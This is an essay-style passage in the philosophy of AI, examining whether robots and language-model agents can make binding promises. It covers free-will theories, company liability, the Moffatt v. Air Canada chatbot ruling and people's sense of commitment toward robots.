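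Even a real gap between reasons and decisions might not help. Kaufmann (2005), in *Self-in-a-Vat*, observes that quantum mechanics also applies to the particles in billiard balls, whose paths are nevertheless predictable. And if Susie's reasons did leave her decision open, a habit or something she happened to see might settle it instead of Susie. Engineers could give the hospital robot a chip that produces random numbers from a quantum process, and use them to make it keep its promises only nine times out of ten. Its reasons would no longer settle what it did, but this would only make it worse at keeping promises.

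Searle would reject the chip, because he wants a conscious self to make the decision for reasons. Kaufmann objects that Searle describes this self as a mere formal requirement on rational action and then gives it the power to cause things. The objection is fair, since Searle doesn't explain how the self uses the openness that quantum physics is supposed to provide.

If instead the experience of the gap is enough, people can have obligations even under determinism. The question is then whether a robot has anything like this experience. A machine choosing between linen and furniture usually can't predict the result before it has done the calculation, so it has to treat both options as open until then. Its position is something like Susie's, except that the machine isn't conscious.

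Requiring the experience would also exclude some people. Someone who smells gas may take the smell as sufficient reason to leave the building and never feel that the matter is open. Small children also act for reasons, but they probably have no view on whether those reasons settle what they do. A reliable friend may keep a promise without ever feeling that she could do otherwise.

Promising does require a more ordinary kind of freedom, as Burman's own example shows. A professor recognises that she has to grade her students' exams within three weeks. The students can complain if she is late, but a stranger can't, because he has no claim on how she spends her time. She could take on this duty because her time was hers to commit. Similarly, a promise made at gunpoint does not bind the person who makes it. This freedom depends on what other people do and what they are entitled to, so it is compatible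 with determinism, and a robot could have it. The robot's time is in a sense its own to promise if the hospital lets it accept or decline requests from the wards, but not if the laundry manager has already assigned every minute of its day.

### Obligations that one can break

An obligation also seems to be something one can violate. A stone cannot violate the law of gravity, and nobody thinks it has a duty to fall. If the filter robot cannot break its promise to the nurse, it may seem more like the stone than like Susie.

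A failure to do what one promised is too weak a test for a violation, because every robot can pass it by running out of battery, and a lift can break down too. We could instead require that the agent has registered the promise, gives it some weight, and breaks it anyway. The penalty robot does this when the furniture job is valuable enough, so a machine can meet the requirement just by being somewhat unreliable. The filter robot doesn't meet the requirement, although the nurse would much rather rely on it.

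A promiser probably doesn't have to be able to break the promise. If a man promises his sister that he will stay in all evening with her baby, and the lock on the front door has jammed without his noticing, he couldn't leave if he tried. He still has an obligation to her, and he keeps it. A critic may answer that he could at least have tried the door, whereas the filter robot never would. But a devoted uncle might never think of trying it either, and he would owe his sister just as much. Something has to count as breaking the promise, so that we can tell whether he has kept it, but he doesn't have to be capable of doing it.

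### Is consciousness the missing element?

To separate freedom from consciousness, we can compare a conscious person in a deterministic world with the unconscious robot whose quantum chip makes its choices undetermined. Most of us would surely find it easier to believe that the person can owe us something. If so, Searle's robots seem unsuitable for obligations mainly because they are unconscious.

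Consciousness can't be enough, because apes are presumably conscious and Searle denies that they can think about obligations. But he treats consciousness as necessary for institutions in general. He says that a world without conscious agents would still have gravity but no money or marriage. On this view, a society of only unconscious robots would have no real promises, whatever the robots recorded about one another.

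The hospital is not such a society, because the nurse is conscious, and so are the other people who would have to accept that the robot owes her linen. Banknotes have an institutional status without being conscious of it, so it seems a robot could too. Searle can answer that a banknote has no obligations, and that whoever has an obligation must be able to recognise it. This is a better argument than the one about the gap, but he would have to show that only a conscious agent can recognise obligations. Agnes still owes Sam his lift while she is asleep, or if she has forgotten it. She could recognise the obligation if somebody reminded her, but the nurse can also remind the robot.

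### What the partners can demand of each other

Kaufmann disagrees with Searle and thinks that reasons for acting belong to a "we", not to an isolated self. If this is right, we should look less at what is inside the robot and more at how it interacts with people.

*Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* compares two philosophical approaches to commitment. On the functional approach, commitments are useful because they reduce uncertainty. Each partner may be unsure whether the other wants to do the job, how to divide it, or whether they know each other's wishes and plans. The normative approach emphasises what each partner is entitled to demand of the other. The paper treats the approaches as complementary and applies both to the museum guide robot Rackham.

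The real Rackham registered at the start of a tour whether the visitor had agreed to it, but made little use of this afterwards. The proposed version, which existed only on paper, would manage two expectations throughout the tour:

| Expectation | During the tour | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor follows the robot | The robot asks the visitor to follow and checks that she does | It stops, looks back and waits, then goes over and asks if everything is all right |
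| The robot matches the visitor's pace | It offers to go faster and moves back and forth to show that it is still engaged | It notices if she calls "Wait for me!", apologises and changes speed |

A robot could do everything in the table without consciousness or a gap, and so take part in much of what people do when they hold each other to commitments. On the functional approach, this may be all that matters, because the visitor knows what to expect. On the normative approach, she must also be *entitled* to complain. A robot can apologise whether or not it owed her anything, and the paper uses "blame" in a deliberately thin sense that carries no moral weight. The visitor's own commitment is puzzling too. If she wanders off to look at a rocket, it is hard to believe that she has wronged Rackham. If she has wronged anybody, it is more likely the museum.

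### Companies and the people behind them

Museums and companies can have obligations although they have no minds of their own. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, says that people create a company out of nothing by declaring that it exists, rather than by counting a building or a group of people as a company. They can then make some people its officers and others its shareholders. The company is an abstract entity with "no physical reality at all".

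A company can owe someone a pension for forty years, even if everyone who signed the agreement dies in that time. The company isn't conscious, so if it really has this obligation, then something can have an obligation without itself being free or conscious.

The obvious reply is that the company acts through people. Its officers know what it owes, decide whether to pay, and could decide not to. Miller's (2025) account of organisations in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* fits this reply. In his example of a cybersecurity department, one team spots threats, another responds to attacks and a third repairs the system. The department's actions consist of the teams' actions, which in turn consist of their members' actions.

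This is a plausible account of how companies act, but the people behind a company do not usually owe its debts. Shareholders in a limited company normally lose only what they invested. The company owes the pension, and its officers don't have to pay it out of their own savings.

Robots also have people who make and run them, so legislators could presumably let a robot own money and owe debts, with a human trustee to act for it. But we would learn little about the robot from this. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with duties as well as rights, and appointed people to act on its behalf. A robot with the same status could owe debts even if it had never kept a promise.

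A manufacturer could not give a robot this status just by announcing it. In a review of *Making the Social World*, Tsohatzidis finds a conflict in Searle's theory. Searle says that declarations create institutional facts simply by representing them as existing, but he also says that such facts need the community's acceptance, which means a declaration is not enough. If a company printed "This robot owes you what it promises" on the box, a nurse would still want to know who pays if the robot doesn't bring the linen.

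### Duties without moral agency

Miller argues that existing and near-future robots cannot have institutional duties because they are not moral agents. He allows that two robots could lift a piano onto a truck together, much as two men do, and that robots might fill a simple role in a warehouse. But a police officer or a doctor has duties that are also moral duties, and Miller says robots cannot recognise these or act for their sake.

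Miller thinks programmers can at best give a robot a detectable substitute for a moral property. They might replace the rule against killing innocent people with a rule against firing at bipeds who carry no weapon or wear no uniform. This could work fairly well in a conventional war, but it fails with spies and terrorists, who try to look like everyone else. Moral principles also depend on one another. For instance, whether a risk to civilians is acceptable depends partly on whether the attack is necessary. He concludes that since robots cannot justify their actions to an authority, only their operators, designers and owners can be accountable.

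Miller's argument is more convincing for soldiers than for robots delivering linen. A robot can detect directly whether there are clean sheets on the ward at noon. It does need judgement to decide whether an emergency excuses it from bringing them, and Miller says that robots can only follow precise rules in narrow domains. That is no longer true of agents built on language models, which can weigh up an unfamiliar emergency and explain their decision.

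Miller can reply that these agents still don't care about morality. But a man who borrows a hundred dollars owes it even if he has no moral feelings. Miller would have to explain why a machine needs to care about morality before it can owe anything, when the man does not. He also says only that institutional duties depend on moral ones "frequently, if not invariably", so some may not. His claim about accountability is more convincing, because it is not clear what a nurse would achieve by demanding a justification from a machine that cannot mind whether she accepts it.

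### Committing oneself by an act of will

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, reach a similar conclusion using Ruth Chang's theory of hard choices. Suppose someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, and neither career is better for her. They aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". She thinks that a person can commit herself to one of them, and that this act of will creates a new reason that decides between them.

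Promises also create new reasons, and Laitinen and Sahlgren call the ability to do this a normative power. They argue that robots don't have this power. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others ought to respect.

They also doubt that people can commit on the robot's behalf. If designers program it always to prefer one of the two options, it no longer faces a hard choice between them, but a slight improvement to the other option will create a new one. Designers may also lack the right kind of authority. Somebody who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election but does not exercise the voters' right to decide it. The robot could phone its user whenever it meets a hard choice, but then the user makes the decision and the robot is no longer fully autonomous.

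These are good reasons to doubt that designers or users can commit on a robot's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren give much less support for the claim that a robot cannot commit *itself*, mostly just asserting that it has no will of the relevant kind. Chang's commitments also differ from promises because the clarinettist has not committed herself to anybody else. Suppose two wards have equally good claims to the last of the linen, and the robot promises it to one of them, so the nurse there stops looking elsewhere. Whether or not the robot has a will, there is now a reason to take the linen to her ward, because she is relying on the promise. However, this may be a reason for the hospital and not for the robot.

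### When a company's machine makes a promise

In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt paid the normal fare, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

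In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

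The tribunal awarded Moffatt compensation for relying on the wrong information because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not enforce a promise, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But contract law can make a company answerable for what its machine agrees to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, people can form contracts with "electronic agents". Two such agents can also form a contract between their users, even if no human has looked at the terms.

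The company therefore has the obligation, and neither the tribunal's decision nor the model law addresses whether the machine could have done otherwise. If a chatbot promises a refund, the customer can complain only to the company. A human clerk who makes the same promise can also bind her employer, but the customer can reproach her too, particularly if she knew that the refund would never come.

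This arrangement works only if there is a company or other person the customer can find. Somebody could set an agent running under a false name, give it an email account and abandon it. The agent could go on making promises to strangers and might keep most of them, but the strangers would have nobody to hold responsible for the ones it broke.

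## What each theory of free will implies for machines

A company can answer for its machine's promises whether or not the machine has free will. If the machine itself is to owe anything, one argument says that it must be able to act otherwise than it does:

1. Whoever makes a commitment takes on an obligation.
2. An agent can have an obligation only if it can do otherwise than it does.
3. A determined agent can never do otherwise than it does.
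4. So a determined agent cannot make a commitment.

The first premise follows from the strict definition of commitment. The third rests on the consequence argument. If determinism is true, what Susie does this afternoon follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before her birth. She has no control over either, so she seems to have no control over what follows from them. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji takes this as strong reason to think that our actions are not up to us in a deterministic world.

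In *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (2021), Haji defends the second premise, starting from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Susie ought to fetch the kids, she can fetch them. It would also be wrong of her to leave them at school, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Haji holds that an act can be wrong for someone only if she can do it. Susie must therefore be able to do either, but if determinism is true, she can do only one.

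Nadine Elzein accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that "ought" implies "can", but denies that it implies "able not to". The example of the babysitter behind the jammed door supports her view, because he owes his sister an evening at home even though he couldn't leave. But the first principle is a problem by itself. In a deterministic world, anyone who breaks a promise was unable to keep it, so if "ought" implies "can", they had no obligation to keep it. Promises would then bind only the people who keep them, and would be of little use. Sam, for example, could never complain that Agnes had failed to come, because her failure would prove that she owed him nothing.

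Anyone who thinks that promises could bind people in a deterministic world must therefore either reject the principle or find a sense of "can" in which Agnes could have come. Patarroyo notes that philosophers are far from agreeing on the principle. Debts are a difficult case for it. A man who has gambled away the money he borrowed can't repay it on Friday, but he still owes it. A defender of the principle might reply that his obligation was to keep enough money while he had it, but the lender would probably say that he is still obliged to repay the loan.

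Harry Frankfurt's best-known example also challenges the principle that "ought implies can". Suppose a neuroscientist has secretly wired up Susie's brain and will make her go to the party if she shows any sign of choosing the school. She chooses the party without his help. She couldn't have fetched the kids, but most people would still blame her. Waters (2018) argues that, on one interpretation, "ought implies can" entails that people are blameworthy only if they could have done otherwise. If that is right, anyone who blames Susie has to reject the principle on that interpretation. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Obligation and Responsibility*, Haji was sympathetic to Frankfurt's examples but came to see a tension between them and his argument about obligation.

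Haji extends the argument about obligations to cover reasons as well. If people have a reason to do something only when they can do it and can also not do it, then nobody in a deterministic world has a reason to do anything, even step out of the way of a bus. One could accept this conclusion, but it seems more likely that the argument relies on too strict a sense of "can".

### The same argument applied to people

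The argument has no premise about programs or engineers. If it is sound and determinism is true, Agnes owes Sam nothing, just as the hospital robot owes the nurse nothing. A critic who wants to exclude only robots therefore has to find some other difference between robots and people.

List quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes each human cell as "a largely autonomous micro-robot" and finds no extra ingredient in people beyond such cells. If people can have free will despite this, a critic can't deny it to machines just because their parts are mechanical. The other reasons a critic could give depend on the theory of free will.

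| Theory | What free will requires | Could a machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism | Undetermined choices that the agent still controls | Nobody knows, but a source of random numbers is not enough |
| Compatibilism: endorsement | Acting on the desire one wants to act on | Yes in outline, though it is hard to tell real endorsement from talk |
| Compatibilism: choice | Comparing the consequences of one's options and acting on the result | Yes, chess programs already do |
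| Compatibilism: explanation | Being best explained as an agent that makes choices | Probably, if the machine is complex enough |
| Free-will scepticism | Control that would make people deserve blame | No, but people don't have it either |

### Libertarianism and the random-number generator

Robert Kane's *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) is among the most careful attempts to describe an undetermined choice. Kane allows that some free acts are determined. Suppose Agnes has become so reliable that she cannot bring herself to let Sam down. She can still drive to the airport freely, provided she is partly responsible for having become that sort of person. But if her character at each stage determined the choices that formed her character at the next, the explanation of her character would go back to before she was born. Kane concludes that some of her choices, which he calls self-forming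 actions, must have had no sufficient cause.

In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that this conflict stirs up activity in her brain that makes it undetermined which effort will succeed. She is trying to do both, so whichever she does, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do for her own reasons. Kane compares her to an angry man who swings his arm down on a glass table to break it. Even if chance affects whether the glass breaks, the man is responsible if it does.

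The quantum chip that makes the hospital robot keep nine promises out of ten gives it a second possible future but no influence over which one happens. Suppose we could return the robot to exactly the same state a hundred times. It would bring the linen about ninety times and move the furniture about ten times, with the same scores, plans and record of its promise each time. Nothing about the robot would explain why it moved the furniture on a particular run instead of bringing the nurse the linen.

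Critics make the same complaint about Kane's businesswoman, and it is the best objection to his theory. She was trying both to help and to get to the meeting, but nothing about her settled which attempt succeeded. Kane can say that either outcome would be hers, because she wanted it and would stand by it. This distinguishes her from the robot with the chip, but it doesn't explain how the choice *between* the outcomes was hers.

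Language models already have something like the chip. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the software then draws one. The software normally uses pseudo-random numbers, which it calculates from a starting number, so the same starting number should in principle give the same reply. Engineers could use a quantum device instead, and no customer would notice. But it would be very odd if switching to a quantum device made a promise of a refund binding.

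Different behaviour from identical agents is weak evidence of freedom. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who calls intending to act "the locus of freedom" because it explains how two agents with the same beliefs and desires may behave differently. Two copies of a language model can also answer the same question differently, but random sampling explains the difference whether or not either copy intended anything.

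Engineers might be able to build what Kane describes by giving a robot two planning programs, one for delivering the linen and one for moving the furniture, and letting the competition between them generate the noise. A libertarian might object that the robot doesn't really want to do either job. That doubt is reasonable, but it is about whether the robot has desires, and it would apply to a deterministic robot too.

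A nurse who wants her linen at noon doesn't want the delivery to be undetermined at noon. Kane's theory doesn't require it to be, since the undetermined choice could come earlier, when the robot decides whether to promise. If libertarianism is true and only free agents can be bound by a promise, the best robot for her would promise freely and then deliver without fail. Nobody knows how to build a robot that promises freely in this sense, or whether human brains work the way Kane suggests.

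### Frankfurt and wanting one's own will

Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites describe themselves as compatibilists. Compatibilists disagree about what free will consists in. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt argued that it depends on how an agent's desires relate to each other. He imagines an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When this addict takes the drug, he does so against his own will. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". Unlike wantons, people have second-order volitions, meaning that they want a particular desire to move them to act. They act freely when it does.

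This account fits promising well, because when Susie promises Jennifer something, she may foresee being tempted to do something else and want the promise to move her when the time comes. The plain maximiser does not evaluate which of its scores should win, so it is a wanton. Engineers could add a component that examines the scores and lowers the one for furniture whenever it might lead the machine to break a promise.

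In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord simulated a robot with a duty to help injured comrades. Whenever it forms the intention to help, a virus takes over its movements and makes it attack them instead. One version of the robot cannot monitor the source of its own actions, so it carries out the attack and draws the absurd conclusion that it intended both to help and to harm. It resembles the unwilling addict, except that it doesn't know it is acting against its will. A version with self-monitoring and control can tell that it is not acting on its own intentions, and it foils the hijacking.

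The usual objection to Frankfurt, which Gary Watson made in 1975, is that a second-order desire is only another desire, and it is unclear why it should represent the agent's own will any better than the first one did. We could ask whether the agent wants to have it, then whether she wants that further desire, and so on. Engineers could likewise put a second scoring program above a robot's first and a third above the second, but the robot wouldn't seem any freer. Frankfurt later said that the series ends when the agent is satisfied with her desires and has no urge to change them. But a simple robot has no urge to change anything, so he would have to say what else satisfaction involves or accept that the robot is satisfied too.

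Language models pose a different problem because they readily say that they want to keep their promises. To test whether such a statement has any effect, we could let an agent edit its own instructions before the temptation arrives. If it tells itself to pay the refund even if that reduces profit, and then pays because of that instruction, its endorsement has affected its behavior. This doesn't show that the agent cares about the customer, but Frankfurt's theory doesn't obviously require that.

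### Dennett, McCarthy and the meaning of "can"

Dennett thought many people worry about losing kinds of free will they have no reason to want. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he discusses Martin Luther, who, when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, supposedly said he could do no other. Dennett regards Luther's choice as free, even if Luther really could not have done otherwise. List replies that Luther could have given in but was unwilling to abandon his values. A friend who has promised to drive you to the airport and says she just can't skip it is in Luther's position, and neither philosopher would think her promise less binding.

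Dennett later argued that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. An animal without a blink reflex will sometimes injure its eyes, and if its descendants evolve the reflex, they will avoid many of those injuries, even in a deterministic world. He also thought that when we ask whether somebody could have done something, we should look at a range of slightly different circumstances. If Agnes would have driven to the airport had her alarm been a little louder or her bed a little colder, then in a sense she could have come. One could object that the alarm was exactly as loud as it was, but Dennett could answer that people usually want to know what somebody is capable of, and they never learn this by repeating exactly the same situation.

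John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted an account of free will definite enough to program. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two parts. The agent first works out what would result from each action open to it, and then does the action whose result it prefers. With two actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in a situation *s*, the rule is

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

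McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who would have two million dollars after one action and one million after the other. John always prefers more money, so anyone who knows this can predict what he will do. But John first considers both actions as possible, then does one of them because he has compared their outcomes. According to McCarthy, this is the most basic part of human free will.

A blink doesn't count, because the animal reacts without comparing anything. A chess program does count, but a program that makes exactly the same moves by looking them up in a finished table doesn't have this kind of free will. Free will therefore depends on how a system works inside, though McCarthy thought that experiments could provide evidence. He proposed letting an ape pull a lever that sends a prize left or right through six movable baffles, towards either the ape or a rival. If the ape practised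 on 32 of the baffles' 64 possible arrangements and then won the prize on the other 32 without more trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was predicting where the prize would go. One could test language models similarly, by giving them choices whose consequences they can't have memorised.

An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), defines a sense of "can" that helps with the argument about obligation. To find out what one part of a deterministic system can do, we imagine cutting its outgoing wires and sending our own signals down them. In his example, three connected machines have numbers as their states, and all start at 0. The first machine sends the signal 2, which moves the second machine, whose state can never decrease, to state 2. If the first had sent 1 instead, the second would have moved to state 1. So the first machine can put the second in state 1, although it won't.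 The third machine can't put the second in state 1, because the first machine's signal of 2 will arrive whatever the third does.

By the same test, Agnes could have come to the airport on a morning when she stayed in bed, because some sequence of signals to her muscles would have got her there. "Ought implies can" therefore doesn't excuse her. A hospital robot that leaves to move furniture could likewise have brought the linen. Its program ensures that it won't, which is a different failing from being unable to.

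The answer depends on where we make the cut. If we control a man's joints directly, he can jump over a building. If we control only his nerves, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learnt. Cuts further back take account of what he knows. If we go far enough, he can do only what he actually does. McCarthy considers that sense of "can" superfluous, but the argument about obligation needs it. An incompatibilist will reply that nobody cut the wires, and that Agnes, in her state, had no way to send other signals. Yet Sam would accept a broken leg as an excuse, but not a brain state that led her to go back to sleep. People's ordinary excuses seem to use a wider sense of "can" than the incompatibilist's.

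The main weakness of McCarthy's theory is that it requires very little for free will. Even a noughts and crosses program has it if it compares moves, and nobody thinks such a program could owe anyone a favour. McCarthy leaves praise and blame out of the theory because he thinks they need more structure. So his kind of free will might be necessary for commitment, but it can't be enough.

Comparison can't be necessary at every moment either. McCarthy points out that practice often replaces it with automatic reaction, and a reliable friend may set off for the airport without comparing anything. Comparison matters more when an agent decides whether to promise. McCarthy lists wedding vows and burning one's bridges as actions by which people deliberately limit their own choices. They may do so because they fear their preferences will change or because the commitment benefits them now, but he found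 the conditions too difficult to formalise. The hospital robot already has the second reason, since the nurse does it a favour only if she believes it will bring the linen.

McCarthy also observes that people rule out options with obviously bad consequences before comparing the rest, and then say they could choose one of the ruled-out options but really can't. The filter robot treats breaking its promise much the same way.

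### Free will as the best explanation

List's test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent that chooses. It rests on three conditions for free will. The system must act towards goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And its intentions must make the difference to what it does, meaning that it would not have done the act if it had lacked the intention, and would still have done it in similar circumstances if it had the intention.

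List argues that a deterministic machine can have alternatives because possibility depends on the level of description. A complete description of the hospital robot's circuits allows only one next step. We might also describe the robot as an agent that has promised linen, knows about the furniture and has enough battery for either job. Many different circuit states fit that description, and they may lead to different actions. So the robot's future can be open at the agent level even though every circuit is deterministic.

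A critic will say this openness comes from leaving out details. The outcome of a coin toss is also open if we ignore exactly how somebody threw the coin. List doesn't have to call the coin free, because a coin has no goals. But the worry about Agnes was that *she*, with all the details filled in, could not have come. Here the critic and List seem to be using different senses of "could", as the critic and McCarthy were.

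List and McCarthy disagree about chess programs. List thinks we can explain such a program just as well without mentioning choices, by treating it as a rule that turns each position into the next, so we shouldn't credit it with free will. By the same reasoning, the filter robot probably doesn't have free will either, because two scores and a filter explain everything it does. An agent built on a language model is much too complicated to explain this way, so it has a better chance of having free will. This is awkward for anyone who thinks commitment requires List's kind of free will. The nurse can rely on the filter robot partly *because* she can read its program, but the easier a machine is to understand without mentioning choices, the weaker the case that it has free will.

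*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, accepts his conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. It allows that machines may have "functional autonomy", but says that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values. According to the critique, this takes consciousness and emotions such as resentment and guilt, which current AI systems lack. The ability to revise ultimate goals may well matter for free will, but it seems less important for promises. The nurse relies on the robot to do what it promised, and a change in its ultimate goals could make that less likely.

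The philosopher Frank Martela went further than List in a 2025 paper in the journal AI and Ethics, arguing that some existing agents meet the three conditions. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his two examples: Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela thinks the only workable way to explain what they do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this "functional free will". He does not claim that they are conscious or have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List broadly agrees but dislikes the distinction because it makes functional free will sound inferior. He thinks free will belongs only to agents and should not be sought in physics.

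The best objection to Martela is that these explanations sometimes fail. List acknowledges that a language model may give inconsistent answers when the user or the wording changes, which suggests that it lacks stable beliefs. He replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so whether models have them is largely a question for experiments. Voyager may have stable goals while it plays, but a promise has to last longer. An agent that freely made a promise on Monday but had no trace of it on Tuesday would satisfy Martela's conditions on both days and still let the customer down.

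Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from developers to the agents, though he grants that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. List agrees and adds that a responsible agent must be capable of moral thought.

### Promising without deserved blame

Pereboom, who devised the cases of Professor Plum, is a free-will sceptic. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he argues that people do not deserve blame if determinism is true, or if their choices are partly a matter of chance. They might deserve it if they could cause their choices in some way that went beyond the events in their brains, but he thinks our best physics makes this unlikely.

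Suppose Pereboom is right, and Susie goes to the party. She doesn't deserve to suffer for it, but Jennifer can still tell her that she has let the children down, ask her to apologise, and find somebody else for next week. Pereboom accepts this forward-looking blame, which is meant to protect people, repair relationships or help wrongdoers improve. Promising mostly requires only this kind of blame. People who lend a friend money want it back and seldom care whether the friend would deserve to feel terrible if she kept it.

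Obligation is a harder problem for Pereboom, because a sceptic may also think that Susie couldn't have fetched the kids. He suggests that "you ought to have come" can still be used as a recommendation, meaning roughly that it would have been better if she had come. According to Elzein, Haji similarly concedes that judgements of good and bad may make sense in a deterministic world even if duties do not. But Jennifer wasn't making a recommendation, because the promise gave her the right to insist.

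A sceptic could reply that insisting is useful before the event. On the morning of the party, neither woman knows what Susie will do, and a reminder from Jennifer may get her to the school. Demands can work this way even in a deterministic world. The demand loses some of its usual meaning only afterwards, when Susie has stayed at the party. This account preserves most of what people use promises for, though someone who thinks a wronged promisee is owed more than future improvement will find it inadequate.

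Scepticism about free will removes one supposed difference between people and robots, because it implies that nobody deserves blame. It would then matter more whether complaining to a robot does any good. The nurse has a reason to complain to a robot that learns from her complaints, but if it cannot learn, she would do better to complain to the manufacturer.

### Robots in the moral community

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that people already treat each other much as engineers treat learning machines. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents it. Breaking the promise would have been just as wrong if the friend had never found out, but the resentment makes promise-breaking unpleasant, and the man may keep his next promise only to avoid more resentment.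 In this respect, Gogoshin writes, "we are programming one another".

People can't observe each other's motives. They seldom ask why someone kept a promise, so they approve whether she did it to impress others or because it was right. Gogoshin concludes that our practices of praise and blame require only the ability to behave reliably according to moral rules. On this view, a robot with that ability would be morally responsible and belong to the moral community, even though it would lack the full autonomy of someone who acts for moral reasons. It could be responsible even if it was programmed to behave well, just as a kind person can deserve praise even if she is incapable of cruelty.

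The argument depends on whether robots can follow moral rules, a question Gogoshin leaves to engineers. Gogoshin also underestimates how much people care about motives. If the man missed the move because he had taken the wrong bus, his friend's resentment would probably disappear, even though the friend still had to move without his help. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives when something has gone wrong, but that is when a promisee needs to decide whether to complain.

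Another difficulty arises from Gogoshin's claim that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity to follow them. This seems to imply that a robot that keeps all its promises is responsible, while a man who has broken every promise he ever made is not. Most of the people he made those promises to would hold him responsible.

Gogoshin takes more seriously the objection that robots cannot feel guilt. When a person lets somebody down, blame can lead to remorse and then to forgiveness. A robot could apologise and offer compensation, but the person it had let down might find this an empty performance. Blaming the robot might also distract people from the humans who were at fault. Gogoshin replies that many people, for example some with addictions or mental illness, cannot give their victims the satisfaction of remorse either, and proposes institutions that would make amends on behalf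 of those who can't, including robots. Such an institution could pay a passenger whose refund never came. It couldn't make the agent that promised the refund feel remorse, but a sceptic like Pereboom would say that the passenger mainly needs the money and some assurance that the agent won't do it again.

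## How people treat robots that seem committed

A passenger waiting for a refund may have no opinion about whether the agent that promised it has free will. Michael and Salice base their own reply to the objection on this kind of indifference. They ask how engineers could build robots that people treat as if they had made commitments, rather than whether robots can make them.

One hypothesis is that people can deny that a robot is able to commit and still respond to it as if it could. People already do this with animals and gadgets. Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, and his dog Woofer bounds over, ready to play fetch. Sam hadn't planned to play, but he may now feel he ought to throw the ball, even though he would deny having promised Woofer anything. When Frank's phone dies just as he needs the address of a party, he may be as angry as if it had betrayed him.

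### A definition without promises

Sam and Woofer exchanged no assurances, so the strict definition of commitment doesn't cover them. Michael and Salice use a looser definition of the sense of commitment. It needs only an outcome G that one agent wants, and a contribution X by a second agent that is crucial to G. In that situation:

- the first agent has a sense that the second is committed to X to the extent that she expects X *because* she wants G and X is crucial to it;
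- the second agent has a sense of being committed to X to the extent that she is motivated by her belief that the first agent expects X.

A sense of commitment comes in degrees. For example, two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke a cigarette together on the balcony every afternoon, though they have never agreed to. One day Polly doesn't turn up. If they have been doing this for two weeks, Polly may feel she owes Pam a brief explanation. She will feel this more strongly if they have been doing it for two years, if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam climbs five flights of stairs to get there.

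The "because" in the definition excludes mere predictions. A nurse who expects linen at noon only because the robot follows a fixed timetable has no sense that it is committed, since she would expect the linen even if she had no use for it. By the same test, Frank's phone is a doubtful example. He presumably expected it to show him the address because it usually does, not because he needed to get to the party.

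Between a human and a robot, the sense of commitment can take four forms:

| Form | What it might be good for |
|---|---|
| The human feels committed to the robot | A patient takes her pills because she thinks her robot nurse expects her to |
| The human feels that the robot is committed to her | A rescue worker takes a risk that makes sense only if the robot does its part |
| The robot is motivated by what the human expects of it | The robot adjusts its plans when somebody is counting on it |
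| The robot expects the human to do her part | The robot can prompt her, and so strengthen her own sense of commitment |

According to Michael and Salice, a robot can meet the last two without feelings if it has states that serve the same function. If the hospital robot registers that the nurse is counting on it and gives this some weight when it chooses between tasks, her expectation motivates it in the relevant sense.

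### What might strengthen it

Michael and Salice list six things that engineers could try. One is to have the robot look after its reputation, which even some fish do. People could then rely on its record, or on what others tell them about it. In a game that Sommerfeld and colleagues studied, gossip influenced how people treated a partner even when they could have checked the partner's behaviour for themselves.

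Emotion could also help. A state that worked like guilt would make breaking a promise less attractive to the robot, much as the penalty does in one version of the hospital robot. Showing emotion could help too, for instance if the robot seemed frustrated when its partner's attempts failed. But robots that look almost human tend to unsettle people, so posture or tone of voice may work better than a face.

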